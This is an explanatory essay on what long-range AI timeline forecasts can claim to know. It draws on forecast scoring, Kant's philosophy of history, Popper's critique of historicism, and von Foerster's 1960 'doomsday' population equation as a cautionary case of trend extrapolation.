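# What long-range AI forecasts, and the narratives of progress behind them, can claim to know

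## Three ways to take a forecast that cannot be repeated

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and how much it will change society when it does. Most forecasters focus on one of two levels. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though the exact definition varies between forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the human authors checked, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which such a level arrives. People often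 quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 timeline for transformative AI had a median of 2052 and a 15% probability of arrival by 2036.

A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain can check that figure after a year by counting how many of the days that received it were wet. Nobody can do this for transformative AI, which will arrive once or never, so it is unclear what sort of claim a date like 2052 is. It might be knowledge, a *working hypothesis* that people adopt for inquiry or planning without believing it outright, or what Immanuel Kant called a *regulative idea*, which guides inquiry or conduct but which nobody asserts as a fact about the world. A ministry that thinks it knows the date will prepare for that date alone. If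 it has only adopted the date as a hypothesis, it will also decide in advance what would make it change the plan.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and progress narratives

Climate scientists have long had to distinguish several kinds of statement about the future. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a chapter from the third assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), treats a projection as a forecast once somebody brands it "most likely". The same distinction works for AI. A *projection* is what would follow if stated assumptions held, without the claim that they will. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability. If a projection's assumptions fail, it may still have been correct reasoning, but failed assumptions don't excuse a forecast that turns out wrong.

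The wording of a claim does not always show whether it is a forecast or a projection. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) measured the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete and extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. They calculated that if progress followed the faster trend of 2024–2025, half the probability would lie in 2027 or even late 2026. They call this a "forecast", but the "if" makes it a projection, and a journalist who leaves out the "if" turns it into a forecast. They also warn that real forecasts will have larger error than their "naive extrapolation".

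A *scenario* is a detailed story of one possible future, for people to think or plan with. The IPCC says it should be coherent and plausible, and that it is not a forecast. The detail that makes a scenario useful also makes it unlikely to come true in full. A story of ten successive events, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of doing so (0.8¹⁰). It would be odd to reject such a story because its fourth event failed to occur. But if the writer also put a date or a probability on that event, that part is a forecast and readers can grade it as one.

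A *progress narrative* orders past events into a direction and extends that direction into the future. One example is the claim that each great invention followed the last more quickly, so the next must come more quickly still. Historians can check whether the events happened, whether the narrator left out periods of slow progress, and whether another choice of events would give another direction. Even if a narrative passes these checks, the direction may not continue. In AI forecasting, such narratives usually make a projection's assumptions look natural, so that the step from projection to forecast seems small.

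### Whether and when

Somebody may have good reason to think that a technology will arrive but no good reason to name the year. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that warns of smarter-than-human AI, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. He was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he helped warn the United States government about nuclear weapons. But he could not have said then that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

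The letter Szilard wrote with Albert Einstein, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces in full, is more hedged than the example suggests. Einstein and Szilard told President Roosevelt it was "almost certain" that physicists could achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium "in the immediate future". That is a claim about whether it could be done, and loosely about when. They were much less sure about bombs, which they called "conceivable" but said might prove too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and they gave no date for one. They asked for permanent contact between the administration and the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and money to speed up the experiments. These requests were sensible in 1939 whether a bomb was six years away, thirty years away, or impossible.

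Claims about whether something will happen also fail differently from claims about when. "Machines will one day do all human work" has no deadline, so waiting can never refute it, but if the claim is that they will do so by 2030, it can be refuted on 1 January 2031. A forecaster who misses a date and then claims only that the thing will happen eventually has given up the part that others could test. A known physical mechanism or a working prototype is evidence mainly about whether something will happen. Rates of improvement, budgets, obstacles and political decisions bear mainly on when, and these are harder to foresee.

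If Anyone Builds It gives two more cases. In 1903 a *New York Times* article said, with some sarcasm, that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the community's estimate for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. A sixteen-year shift within two years suggests that the forecasters had little basis for any particular date. If Anyone Builds It concludes that people must be ready to act without a date, which follows from these cases, but they don't show that the next surprise will also be an early arrival. People tell stories about aeroplanes and atomic bombs because those inventions arrived, and few people collect the confident predictions of things that never did.

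### What would earn each status, and what would take it away

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Some philosophers doubt that any such list of conditions can succeed. Process reliabilists replace the third condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that they define knowledge as true belief produced by a process that yields mostly true beliefs. On either account, a lucky guess is not knowledge. Someone who bet in 1939 on a test in 1945 would have been right without knowing that it would happen. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse does know that it will happen, because the theory is well supported and the method has worked many times.

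A forecast counts as knowledge if it is true and rests either on sufficient evidence or on a method with a good record on similar questions. If the method turns out to be unreliable, the forecast was not knowledge, even if it came true. Probabilities complicate this, since nothing that happens by 2036 could make Cotra's "15% by 2036" true or false. Cotra could have known only that 15% was the right figure on the evidence, and the case for that rests entirely on the method and its inputs.

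It is also hard to decide which method to judge. Philosophers call this the generality problem. PhilPapers' *the generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that they are looking at a computer. The method behind that belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception under favourable conditions, or as visual perception under favourable conditions at that place and time. The method behind a forecast of AGI from computing trends can likewise be described as extrapolation, as extrapolation of exponential trends, or as extrapolation of exponential trends by people who work in the industry, and these may well have different track records.

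A working hypothesis needs less. Nobody has to believe it, but there must be tests it could fail before the final date, and people who plan with it must do better than they would without it. Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to this, though they do not use the term. They note that defence planners prepare for plausible, consequential and demanding contingencies without first agreeing on the probability of an attack. Planners should treat forecasts of AGI the same way and set triggers for reassessment. If AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own, for example, or automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines. A planner who has adopted a short timeline also needs the opposite kind of trigger, a result whose absence by a set date would end the plan. People should drop a working hypothesis when it fails such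 a test, or when the drawbacks of the plans built on it outweigh the benefits. The letter of 1939 fits this status well, because its writers thought the bomb possible, proposed steps that were modest compared with the danger, and asked for further experiments that could have shown them to be wrong.

A regulative idea needs neither a date nor a probability. A physician who works as if every illness has a cause will keep looking when the first ten tests find nothing. A patient whose illness stays unexplained does not refute the idea, because it is a rule for looking and predicts nothing about that patient. The idea is worth keeping if the people who follow it discover more, or act better, than they otherwise would. It is not worth keeping if following it goes badly over many cases, for example because people search for things that are not there or explain away contrary evidence. One outcome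 is not enough to decide this, but that protection is harmless only while nobody asserts the idea as a fact. A dated forecast makes a poor regulative idea. "AGI by 2030" can serve as a planning assumption, but a person who announced it as knowledge in 2025 cannot say in 2031 that it was only a guide.

The same sentence can have different statuses for different people. A modeller may claim to know what a ministry merely plans with.

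### How to score a probability, and why one event says little

Forecasters score probabilities by comparing them with what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report 90%. The *logarithmic score* takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident errors much more severely.

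A set of forecasts is *calibrated* when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For a single event, the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so any forecast in between looks miscalibrated.

A single event can still provide some evidence for one forecaster over another. Suppose A gives a 10% probability to transformative AI by the end of 2030 and B gives 50%. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome.

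| Outcome by the end of 2030 | A gave it | B gave it | Evidence | Brier score of A | Brier score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives | 10% | 50% | 5 to 1 for B | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| It does not arrive | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 for A | 0.01 | 0.25 |

After an arrival, a reader who began with no preference between A and B would put about 83% on B being the better forecaster. After a non-arrival, the same reader would put only about 64% on A. A reader who began at 9 to 1 in A's favour would still favour A after an arrival, by 9 to 5. If the two forecasts had been 10% and 5%, a non-arrival would have favoured the lower one by less than 1.06 to 1.

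Repeated questions would change this quickly. If A and B gave the same two figures on ten independent questions and one of the ten events occurred, the evidence would favour A by about 40 to 1. If five occurred, it would favour B by about 165 to 1. With transformative AI there is only one question, and the answer comes after the decisions the forecast was meant to inform.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a trusted theory, or showing a record of skill, and that all of these fail for human extinction through AI. There is no good *reference class*, meaning a set of past cases to compare with the new one, and skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting something so different. They also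 calculate how many forecasts of rare events an evaluator would need to distinguish a forecaster who always states the true probability from one who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first gets the better score, the evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

That calculation concerns very small probabilities, so it does little to undermine a timeline that puts 50% on a date in the next few decades. The objection about similar cases does apply to timelines. Defenders of such figures reply that "unlikely" means different things to different people, and that two forecasters who write down numbers can at least find out which events would change their estimates. This is a good reason to state probabilities, but it gives no reason to believe them.

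### Substitutes for repetition

Forecasters and their critics can partly make up for the missing repetitions with five kinds of check:

- **Hindcasts:** apply the method to the data of an earlier date and see what it would have predicted.
- **Graded sub-predictions:** score the smaller and nearer claims inside a long forecast as their dates pass.
- **Other forecasts by the same method:** find out how the method did on questions that already have answers.
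- **Checks of a model's inputs:** ask whether the data and estimates that go into the model are sound.
- **Comparison with rivals:** ask which forecast gave the highest probability to what has happened so far.

All of these checks are indirect. A modeller who runs a hindcast already knows how the period turned out and may have built the model to fit it. Sub-predictions and earlier forecasts have a problem that Sarma and colleagues call limited transferability. A forecaster who is well calibrated on whether a system will pass a given test next year may still be badly calibrated on when AGI will come.

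Readers can check a forecast's inputs without waiting for its outcome. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a preprint, began as an attempt to forecast AI capabilities from public data and became an audit of that data. Costa selected 62 AI systems and looked for two figures on each: an estimate of the computation used to train it, and its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate (here 50%). Only seven systems had both. All 35 systems whose developers had published the model's parameters had a computation estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a computation estimate. The sample is Costa's own selection, not a census. Any curve that links computation to time horizon in this sample rests on seven closed systems, and developers'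 choices about what to disclose largely determined which seven.

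## Kant's universal history and Popper's objection

Kant, who gave regulative ideas their name, also wrote one of the best-known progress narratives in philosophy, *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). In it he asked whether human history has a direction even though the people who make it follow no common plan. He thought it might, and that it leads towards states that have just constitutions and live at peace with one another. In the twentieth century the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, whatever direction it seems to have had so far.

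### The guiding thread

Kant begins with the yearly tables of marriages, births and deaths in large countries, which are regular even though each person decides freely whether to marry. He compares them with the weather, which nobody can predict day by day but which keeps plants growing and rivers flowing. He hopes that history will show a similar regularity to anyone who looks at the whole species over a long time. He seeks only a clue to it, a "guiding thread", and leaves the discovery of its laws to some future Kepler or Newton of history.

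Kant assumes that nature gives no creature a capacity in vain, so every natural capacity will eventually develop fully. Human reason develops through trial, practice and teaching. Because one life is too short for this, he concludes that reason can develop fully only in the species, over many generations. Evolutionary biology has since removed much of the support for his first assumption, because species often keep organs they no longer use.

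The mechanism Kant proposes, *unsocial sociability*, depends less on purposes in nature. People want company, but each also wants everything to go their own way and expects resistance from others who want the same. Vanity, greed and the desire for power then drive them to overcome their laziness and develop their talents. Kant compares them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. The same rivalry forces people to accept laws, since they cannot live together for long without them. It later forces states, after wars, debts and exhaustion, to form a league of nations.

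In the Eighth Thesis Kant writes that history "can be seen" as the realization of nature's secret plan for a perfect constitution and matching relations between states. *The hidden plan of nature* (2009), a chapter on this thesis, treats it as the turning point of the essay. Kant says that experience reveals "something, but very little" of the plan. He compares the task of discerning it to working out the sun's course among the stars from the observations made so far, because humanity has followed its path for so short a time. As evidence for the plan, he argues that a state that neglects education and culture loses power to its rivals, and that a state that restricts civil freedom damages its commerce and therefore its strength abroad. He also argues that war is becoming so expensive, and its results so uncertain, that rulers will come to doubt its value. Historians can test these causal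 claims without accepting any plan of nature.

Kant also says in the Eighth Thesis that the idea of progress can help bring progress about, "though only from afar", because people who expect a better age may act to hasten it. In the Ninth he adds that writing a history of this progress helps too. He expects later generations to care about past governments mainly for what they did for or against world citizenship, which gives rulers who want lasting fame a reason to support it. He calls this a minor motive for writing such a history.

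Kant knew that a history written to fit an idea might be no better than a novel. He replied that the idea helps to arrange what would otherwise be a "planless conglomeration of human actions", and that he did not mean to replace the work of empirical historians. But arranging history around an idea also means selecting which events to include. Kant's history runs from Greece through Rome to modern Europe, treats other peoples as episodes, and supposes that Europe will probably end up giving laws to the rest of the world. A historian who began in China, or who counted the freedoms people lost as carefully as those they won, might well find a different direction.

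### Regulative and constitutive uses of an idea

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguishes two uses of the ideas that reason produces. In a *constitutive* use, someone treats the idea as the concept of a real object and claims to know something about that object. Kant rejects this use for ideas that go beyond all possible experience. In a *regulative* use, the idea directs inquiry towards a goal that inquirers may never reach. Kant compares this use to a mirror, in which the lines of sight seem to come from an object behind the glass. Nothing is there, but the illusion lets us see what is behind our backs.

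One of Kant's examples comes from psychology. The human mind shows sensation, imagination, memory, wit and other powers, and a good investigator tries to reduce them to fewer, perhaps to a single fundamental power. Kant writes, "We do not assert that such a power must necessarily be met with". We only look for it, because looking brings order to what we know. He pairs this rule with an opposite one, which tells naturalists to look for further differences within every kind they identify. The two rules would conflict as descriptions of nature, but a researcher can follow both. A historian who looks for progress could likewise make it a rule to look for reversals too.

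Kant does not entirely separate the two uses. He says that reason could not require us to look for unity in nature unless we presupposed that nature has it, because otherwise reason would set a goal that might be inconsistent with how nature is. Someone who seriously follows a regulative idea will find it hard not to believe it to some degree.

The 1784 essay has the same tension. Its phrases "can be seen" and "guiding thread" suggest a way to arrange the evidence. But Kant also makes two claims about the world. He writes that people can "confidently infer" the reality of the great change he describes from the little they have observed, and that nobody could reasonably hope for it without presupposing a natural plan. The regulative reading is easier to defend, but it requires readers to discount some of what he wrote.

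### Prophets who make the events they foretell

Kant returned to the question in 1798, in an essay on whether the human race is constantly progressing, and considered three answers. *Moral terrorism* holds that humanity is getting steadily worse, and *eudaimonism* that it is getting steadily better. *Abderitism*, which he named after a Greek town with a reputation for foolishness, holds that gains and losses cancel out. Merritt's *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress* connects the essay to Kant's debate with the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, who thought that individuals progress while humanity as a whole swings back and forth.

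Kant argued that experience alone cannot settle whether humanity is progressing. People are free to act differently from before, so a long improvement might now turn into decline, or a long decline into improvement. He answered the question of how anyone could then foretell history by saying that prophets can do so if they themselves bring about what they predict. Honneth (2007) explains in *Die Unhintergehbarkeit des Fortschritts* that this answer was mockery. Kant had in mind prophets, politicians and clergymen who foretold decline and helped to cause it by their own misdeeds. Politicians who called their subjects stubborn and rebellious, for example, had made them so by unjust coercion.

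Popper later used the term *Oedipus effect* for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. In the legend, Oedipus fulfils the prophecy about him through the steps he and his parents take to escape it. Kant ridiculed prophets of decline for helping to cause the decline they predicted, although he had counted on a gentler form of the effect in 1784. A prediction that comes true in this way shows that the prophet had influence, but it is poor evidence that the prophet understood where history was going.

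Kant therefore looked for a sign of progress that the people predicting it had not brought about themselves. In *The Contest of Faculties*, where the essay appeared, he claimed to find one in "an occurrence in our own times". He meant the response to the French Revolution, and he cared less about what the revolutionaries did than about the people who watched from abroad. They openly sympathized with the revolution, though they had nothing to gain and ran some risk by saying so. Kant thought that only a moral disposition in humanity could explain this, and he predicted that progress would never again be wholly reversed. He did not say when it would reach its goal. He compared the prediction to games of chance, where a player can expect a favourable combination to turn up eventually without knowing whether he will live to see it.

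Kant gives no date for this outcome, but his claim is still a forecast, and the evidence for it is thin. The onlookers' sympathy shows that many people in the 1790s cared about justice in another country, but not that such people will prevail.

### Popper's argument

Popper developed his main arguments by 1935, published them as articles in 1944 and 1945, and brought them out as a book, *The Poverty of Historicism*, in 1957. By *historicism* he meant the view that the social sciences should predict history by finding the laws of its development. In the preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes and outlines, he says that he had earlier shown historicism only to be a poor method and had now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the refutation has three steps:

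1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Few people would dispute that knowledge shapes history, since vaccines, steam engines and artificial fertilizer changed how many people live and how they work. Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that future knowledge is unpredictable, or in his words, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance, because if it reached tomorrow's result today, the result would be today's. He extended this to societies of predictors that share what they know.

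The argument still allows an outsider to predict a discovery if they already know what will be discovered. A teacher who knows Pythagoras' theorem can predict that a bright pupil will work it out by Friday. But nobody already knows what humanity as a whole has yet to discover.

Popper also limited his conclusion that nobody can predict the course of history. He ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and he accepted predictions of what will follow under stated conditions. For example, an economist may predict that a cap on rents will reduce the supply of housing, and that prediction can fail. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, held that Popper's critique overshoots its goal, and asked how people can study long-range futures while making claims that can fail.

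Marxists were among Popper's main targets. One defence of Marx, which Mises Wire mentions and sets aside, is that he described tendencies without claiming that any outcome was inevitable. If that is right, Popper's argument does not apply to him, but then his followers cannot claim to know that capitalism will end. Novack, a Marxist, objects in *Understanding History* that the purpose of science, including social science, is to foresee correctly and so act effectively. This explains why people want to predict history, but it does not show that they can.

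### Trends and laws

Popper thought that historicists confuse trends with laws. A *law*, in his sense, is a universal statement that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A *trend* is a fact about a particular place and period, such as two centuries of population growth in one country. We can make predictions from a law and the present conditions, but from a trend only if the conditions behind it persist. A trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade. People who forget those conditions will extend the trend as if it didn't depend on them.

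Popper also argued that the development of humanity is a single process, with no others to compare it to. Nobody could learn that a caterpillar will turn into a butterfly by watching only that caterpillar, however carefully; we know it will because we have seen other caterpillars change. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is nearly isolated from outside influences and its motions repeat, but modern societies are not isolated and their history does not repeat in this way.

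Kant's expectation of a league of nations depends on conditions in this way. Repeated wars can teach states to accept common laws only if each war leaves states that are able to learn. Nuclear weapons, which nobody could have allowed for in 1784, have made it possible that a war would leave none. Kant considered the possibility that human discord might end in "a hell of evils" and destroy civilization. He set it aside because he found it unreasonable to see purpose in every part of nature and deny it to the whole. This argument already assumes that nature has a plan, so it gives no independent reason to think that the conditions will hold.

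Rozov (1997) calls Popper's critique formidable but thinks its standard is too strict for social science. Instead of one universal law of history, he proposes that researchers look for stable combinations of local or middle-range laws. Kant's claim that a state cannot neglect education without losing power to its rivals might be one such law. A set of these laws could support conditional predictions, which Popper did not object to. But the combination could support a prediction about the next two centuries only if it stayed stable for that long, and a new discovery could make it unstable.

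### Can anyone foresee a discovery, or put odds on it?

Popper's argument works best against a prediction that already contains the discovery. A mathematician who can write out next year's proof today already has it. But people can often describe a discovery in part before anyone makes it. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the approximate atomic weight and density of an unknown element that would fill a gap below aluminium in his periodic table. Another chemist discovered the element, gallium, four years later. People can also describe an invention by what it would do, as Einstein and Szilard described an atomic bomb in 1939, when nobody knew how to make one.

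*What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on the philosophy of history, quotes an example from the philosopher Louis Mink. We may be able to predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many people will leave, when, or where they will go. Mink wrote that every event may be predictable under some description but is not under others. So a person can foresee that something will be discovered without foreseeing what it will be.

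A thin description of a future discovery is not evidence that it will happen, though. Alchemists could say exactly what the philosopher's stone would do, but no such stone existed. A prediction that someone will discover how to do something needs support, such as Mendeleev's well-tested regularity with a gap in it or Szilard's physical mechanism. Even a sound prediction leaves out most of what a government would want to know, such as what the invention will cost and who will control it.

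Someone might try to avoid Popper's conclusion by giving probabilities instead of predictions. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a forum post about a talk by the physicist David Deutsch, reports his objection that we do not know the possible outcomes, the steps that lead to them, or the options people will have, and so cannot apply probability or expected utility to such a future at all.

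This goes too far, because a forecaster does not have to list every possible future. "A league of all states exists by 2100" and "it does not" cover every case, including those nobody has imagined, and a forecaster can divide 100% between the two. Justifying the division is much harder. Suppose a historian counts twenty decades of progress in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating how likely a run is to continue, gives another such decade a probability of (20 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 95%. It gives twenty more in a row a probability of only 21/41, or about 51%. Both figures assume that each decade is like a draw from an urn in which the share of good decades is unknown but fixed. Popper's point about trends is that a new discovery may change that share.

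Kant's marriage tables largely avoid this difficulty. They cover thousands of couples every year, and statisticians can notice when the rate begins to change and correct their figures. Human history as a whole, however, is a single case. A probability for its outcome does not contradict Popper, since it is not a definite prediction, but its size still depends on the assumption that past conditions will last.

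### Danto on describing the present

The American philosopher Arthur Danto raised a problem about the present as well as the future. In a 1962 article he imagined an *Ideal Chronicler* who knows and writes down every event the moment it happens. In 1618 the Chronicler could record that rebels in Prague threw officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could yet know how long the fighting would last. When Isaac Newton was born, the Chronicler could not record that this birth was more important than any other.

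Danto called a description of an event that refers to a later one a *narrative sentence*. Historians need such sentences to say why an event mattered. Because we are, as he put it, "temporally provincial with regard to the future", even a complete record of the present would be inadequate as history.

Progress narratives are full of such sentences about their own time. Kant calls a union of states "the halfway mark in the development of mankind", which assumes he knows where the other half leads. He says an international government exists in his day as a rough outline, but a few treaties and shared feelings are the outline of a government only if a government follows. If none does, later historians will describe the same treaties differently. The events that seem to show where history is going may do so only because the narrator has already assumed the ending.

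*What did Danto show?* accepts Danto's examples but denies that they set history apart from science. When a group of animals splits off from its population, biologists cannot tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later. In other cases, the evidence is already visible, but observers lack the concept they need to recognize it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley, and neither noticed the marks of glaciers all around them. Old astronomical photographs turned out to contain images of black holes. The paper concludes that this has little practical importance, because researchers already know that some explanations must wait and that later researchers may have better concepts.

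That is reasonable advice for historians, who can wait. A forecaster who relies on a progress narrative has to decide now which current events are beginnings and which are dead ends, possibly without the concepts that later historians will use.

### A hope without a date

On the regulative reading, Kant instructs historians to look for progress towards lawful peace and citizens to work for it. Neither instruction is a prediction, so Popper's argument does not apply to them and one bad decade does not refute them. The wars that followed the French Revolution began in 1792, eight years after the essay, and went on with short breaks until 1815. A person could live through all of them and still think it right to work for a league of nations. In 1793 Kant defended the hope by arguing that he did not have to prove that humanity will improve, because the duty to work for improvement stands unless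 somebody shows that improvement is impossible.

On the regulative reading, the idea can no longer supply dates or odds. Its followers must give up the "halfway mark", the confident inference of 1784 and the prediction of 1798. The idea could not have helped a minister decide in 1784 whether his country would need an army in twenty years, though he could have learned something from Kant's separate claims about trade, debt and rivalry between states, which can serve as working hypotheses. The idea may also do less to bring about progress once nobody asserts it as true. Kant wrote that people care about the most distant age of humanity if they can expect it "with certainty", and the regulative reading removes that certainty.

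Following Kant's idea can still lead people into mistakes that count against it. Kant thanks nature for "heartless competitive vanity" and describes wars as nature's attempts to create new relations among states. A reader guided by this may tolerate a preventable war because they expect it to bring peace closer eventually.

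## The 1960 equation that put infinite population at 13 November 2026

Popper warned in 1957 that a trend can end when the conditions behind it change. Three years later, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), at the University of Illinois, extended one of the longest trends for which anyone has numbers. *Doomsday* fitted a formula to estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and the formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The researchers did not expect this to happen, and it didn't. But the formula had fit the data well, and some people who expect AI to speed up economic growth use a closely related one.

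### How cooperation leads to infinity

The simplest model of a population is dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of individuals and a is births minus deaths per individual per year. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. Growth then slows until the population levels off, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

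Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form larger and larger coalitions, until humanity as a whole plays a two-player game against nature. A bigger population might then invent more and live better, so that a rises with N:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and k have to come from data. The rest is calculus:

1. Put this expression for a into the growth equation, which gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).
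2. Collect the terms in N on one side and integrate. The result is kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t), where t₀ is a constant of integration.
3. Solve for N, which gives N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

As the date t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. This is *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate rises with size, so N reaches infinity at a finite date. An exponential curve gets very large but stays finite on every date.

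The growth rate is k divided by the years left until t₀. If k is about 1, the population grows by about 1% a year when 100 years are left, 2% when 50 are left, and 10% when 10 are left. The population doubles when the time left, τ, has shrunk to τ/2^(1/k), so the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ. With the value k = 0.990 that von Foerster and colleagues found, the doubling time is 0.503τ, or about half the time left. (The article prints 0.445, which does not follow from its formula.) A population with 100 years left doubles in about 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and an unlimited number of doublings fits into the century.

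### The fit to two thousand years of estimates

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population for dates between the time of Christ and 1958, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The method of least squares gave them these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average (the root mean square). The date the equation gave, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November, with a margin of five and a half years either way. The choice of the 13th, a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday, was a joke, since the margin was too wide to identify a day.

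The margin itself may be too narrow. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, doubts that all three constants were estimated together. He thinks it most likely that t₀ was chosen first, somewhat informally, and that a straight line was then fitted to the logarithms with t₀ held fixed. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the curve, points out that t₀ = 2100 with k = 1.17 also looks like a reasonable fit. That is a judgement by eye, and it takes in data from after 1960, but if the end date can move by seventy years and the curve still looks right, the fit does not determine the date very well.

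### What Charlemagne could have predicted

Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the evidence available to them. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Von Foerster's group put its own accuracy at about 10 years, noting that it had to extend the data only 4% beyond the last observation.

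The errors are distances from 2026, the date the full data set had produced. No event had confirmed that date, so the hindcast could show only that the early and late parts of the data agree with each other, not that the method gets better with practice.

The errors also had to shrink as the date approached. The formula gives the time left as k divided by the current growth rate, so faster growth leaves less time. A 20% error in the time left would have been about 45 years in 1800 and about 13 in 1960. Forecasts of this kind will converge for as long as growth keeps accelerating along the curve, even if the acceleration is about to stop.

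All four forecasters would have relied on the same pattern of growth, in which more food and better technology meant more people throughout those centuries. Neither the rulers nor anyone in 1960 had data on how many children people would want once nearly all children survived.

The figure of 4% measures the extrapolation in years, but it was much larger when measured in doublings. According to the formula, the population doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and would double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

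### How the formula did

The constants of 1960 give a population for any later date, which anyone can compare with the estimates of the United Nations.

| Date | Formula | United Nations estimate | Formula divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 0.9 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.1 |
| Mid-2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.6 |

The error margin in t₀ is too small to explain the formula's overestimate for 2020. If t₀ were five and a half years later and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would still give about 15 billion.

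For more than thirty years, though, the formula's figures were too low. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, who followed the debate for decades, lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Papers on World Population*. The title was right, because the formula gives 4.7 billion for the middle of that year, when the real population was about 5 billion. The formula caught up with the real population only around 1993.

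By then the growth rate had already fallen below what the formula required. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required more than 2.1% from about 1980, and 13% for 2019. Population totals are slow to reflect such a change because they include all past growth. Someone recalculating doomsday from the current growth rate alone would have scheduled it in 1968 for about 2015, and in 2019 for about 2118.

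### Projection or forecast?

The article's subtitle makes a projection that population will approach infinity on the given date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Elsewhere in the article, von Foerster and colleagues drop that condition and make forecasts. They write that "we can predict doomsday within approximately ten years", and conclude "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations, so that people will be squeezed to death before they can starve.

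The prediction of infinite population was mainly a warning. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe it and used the equation as an attention-getting way to show that any population with accelerating growth is heading for trouble. He and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, and they mentioned others' proposals for achieving this, including heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

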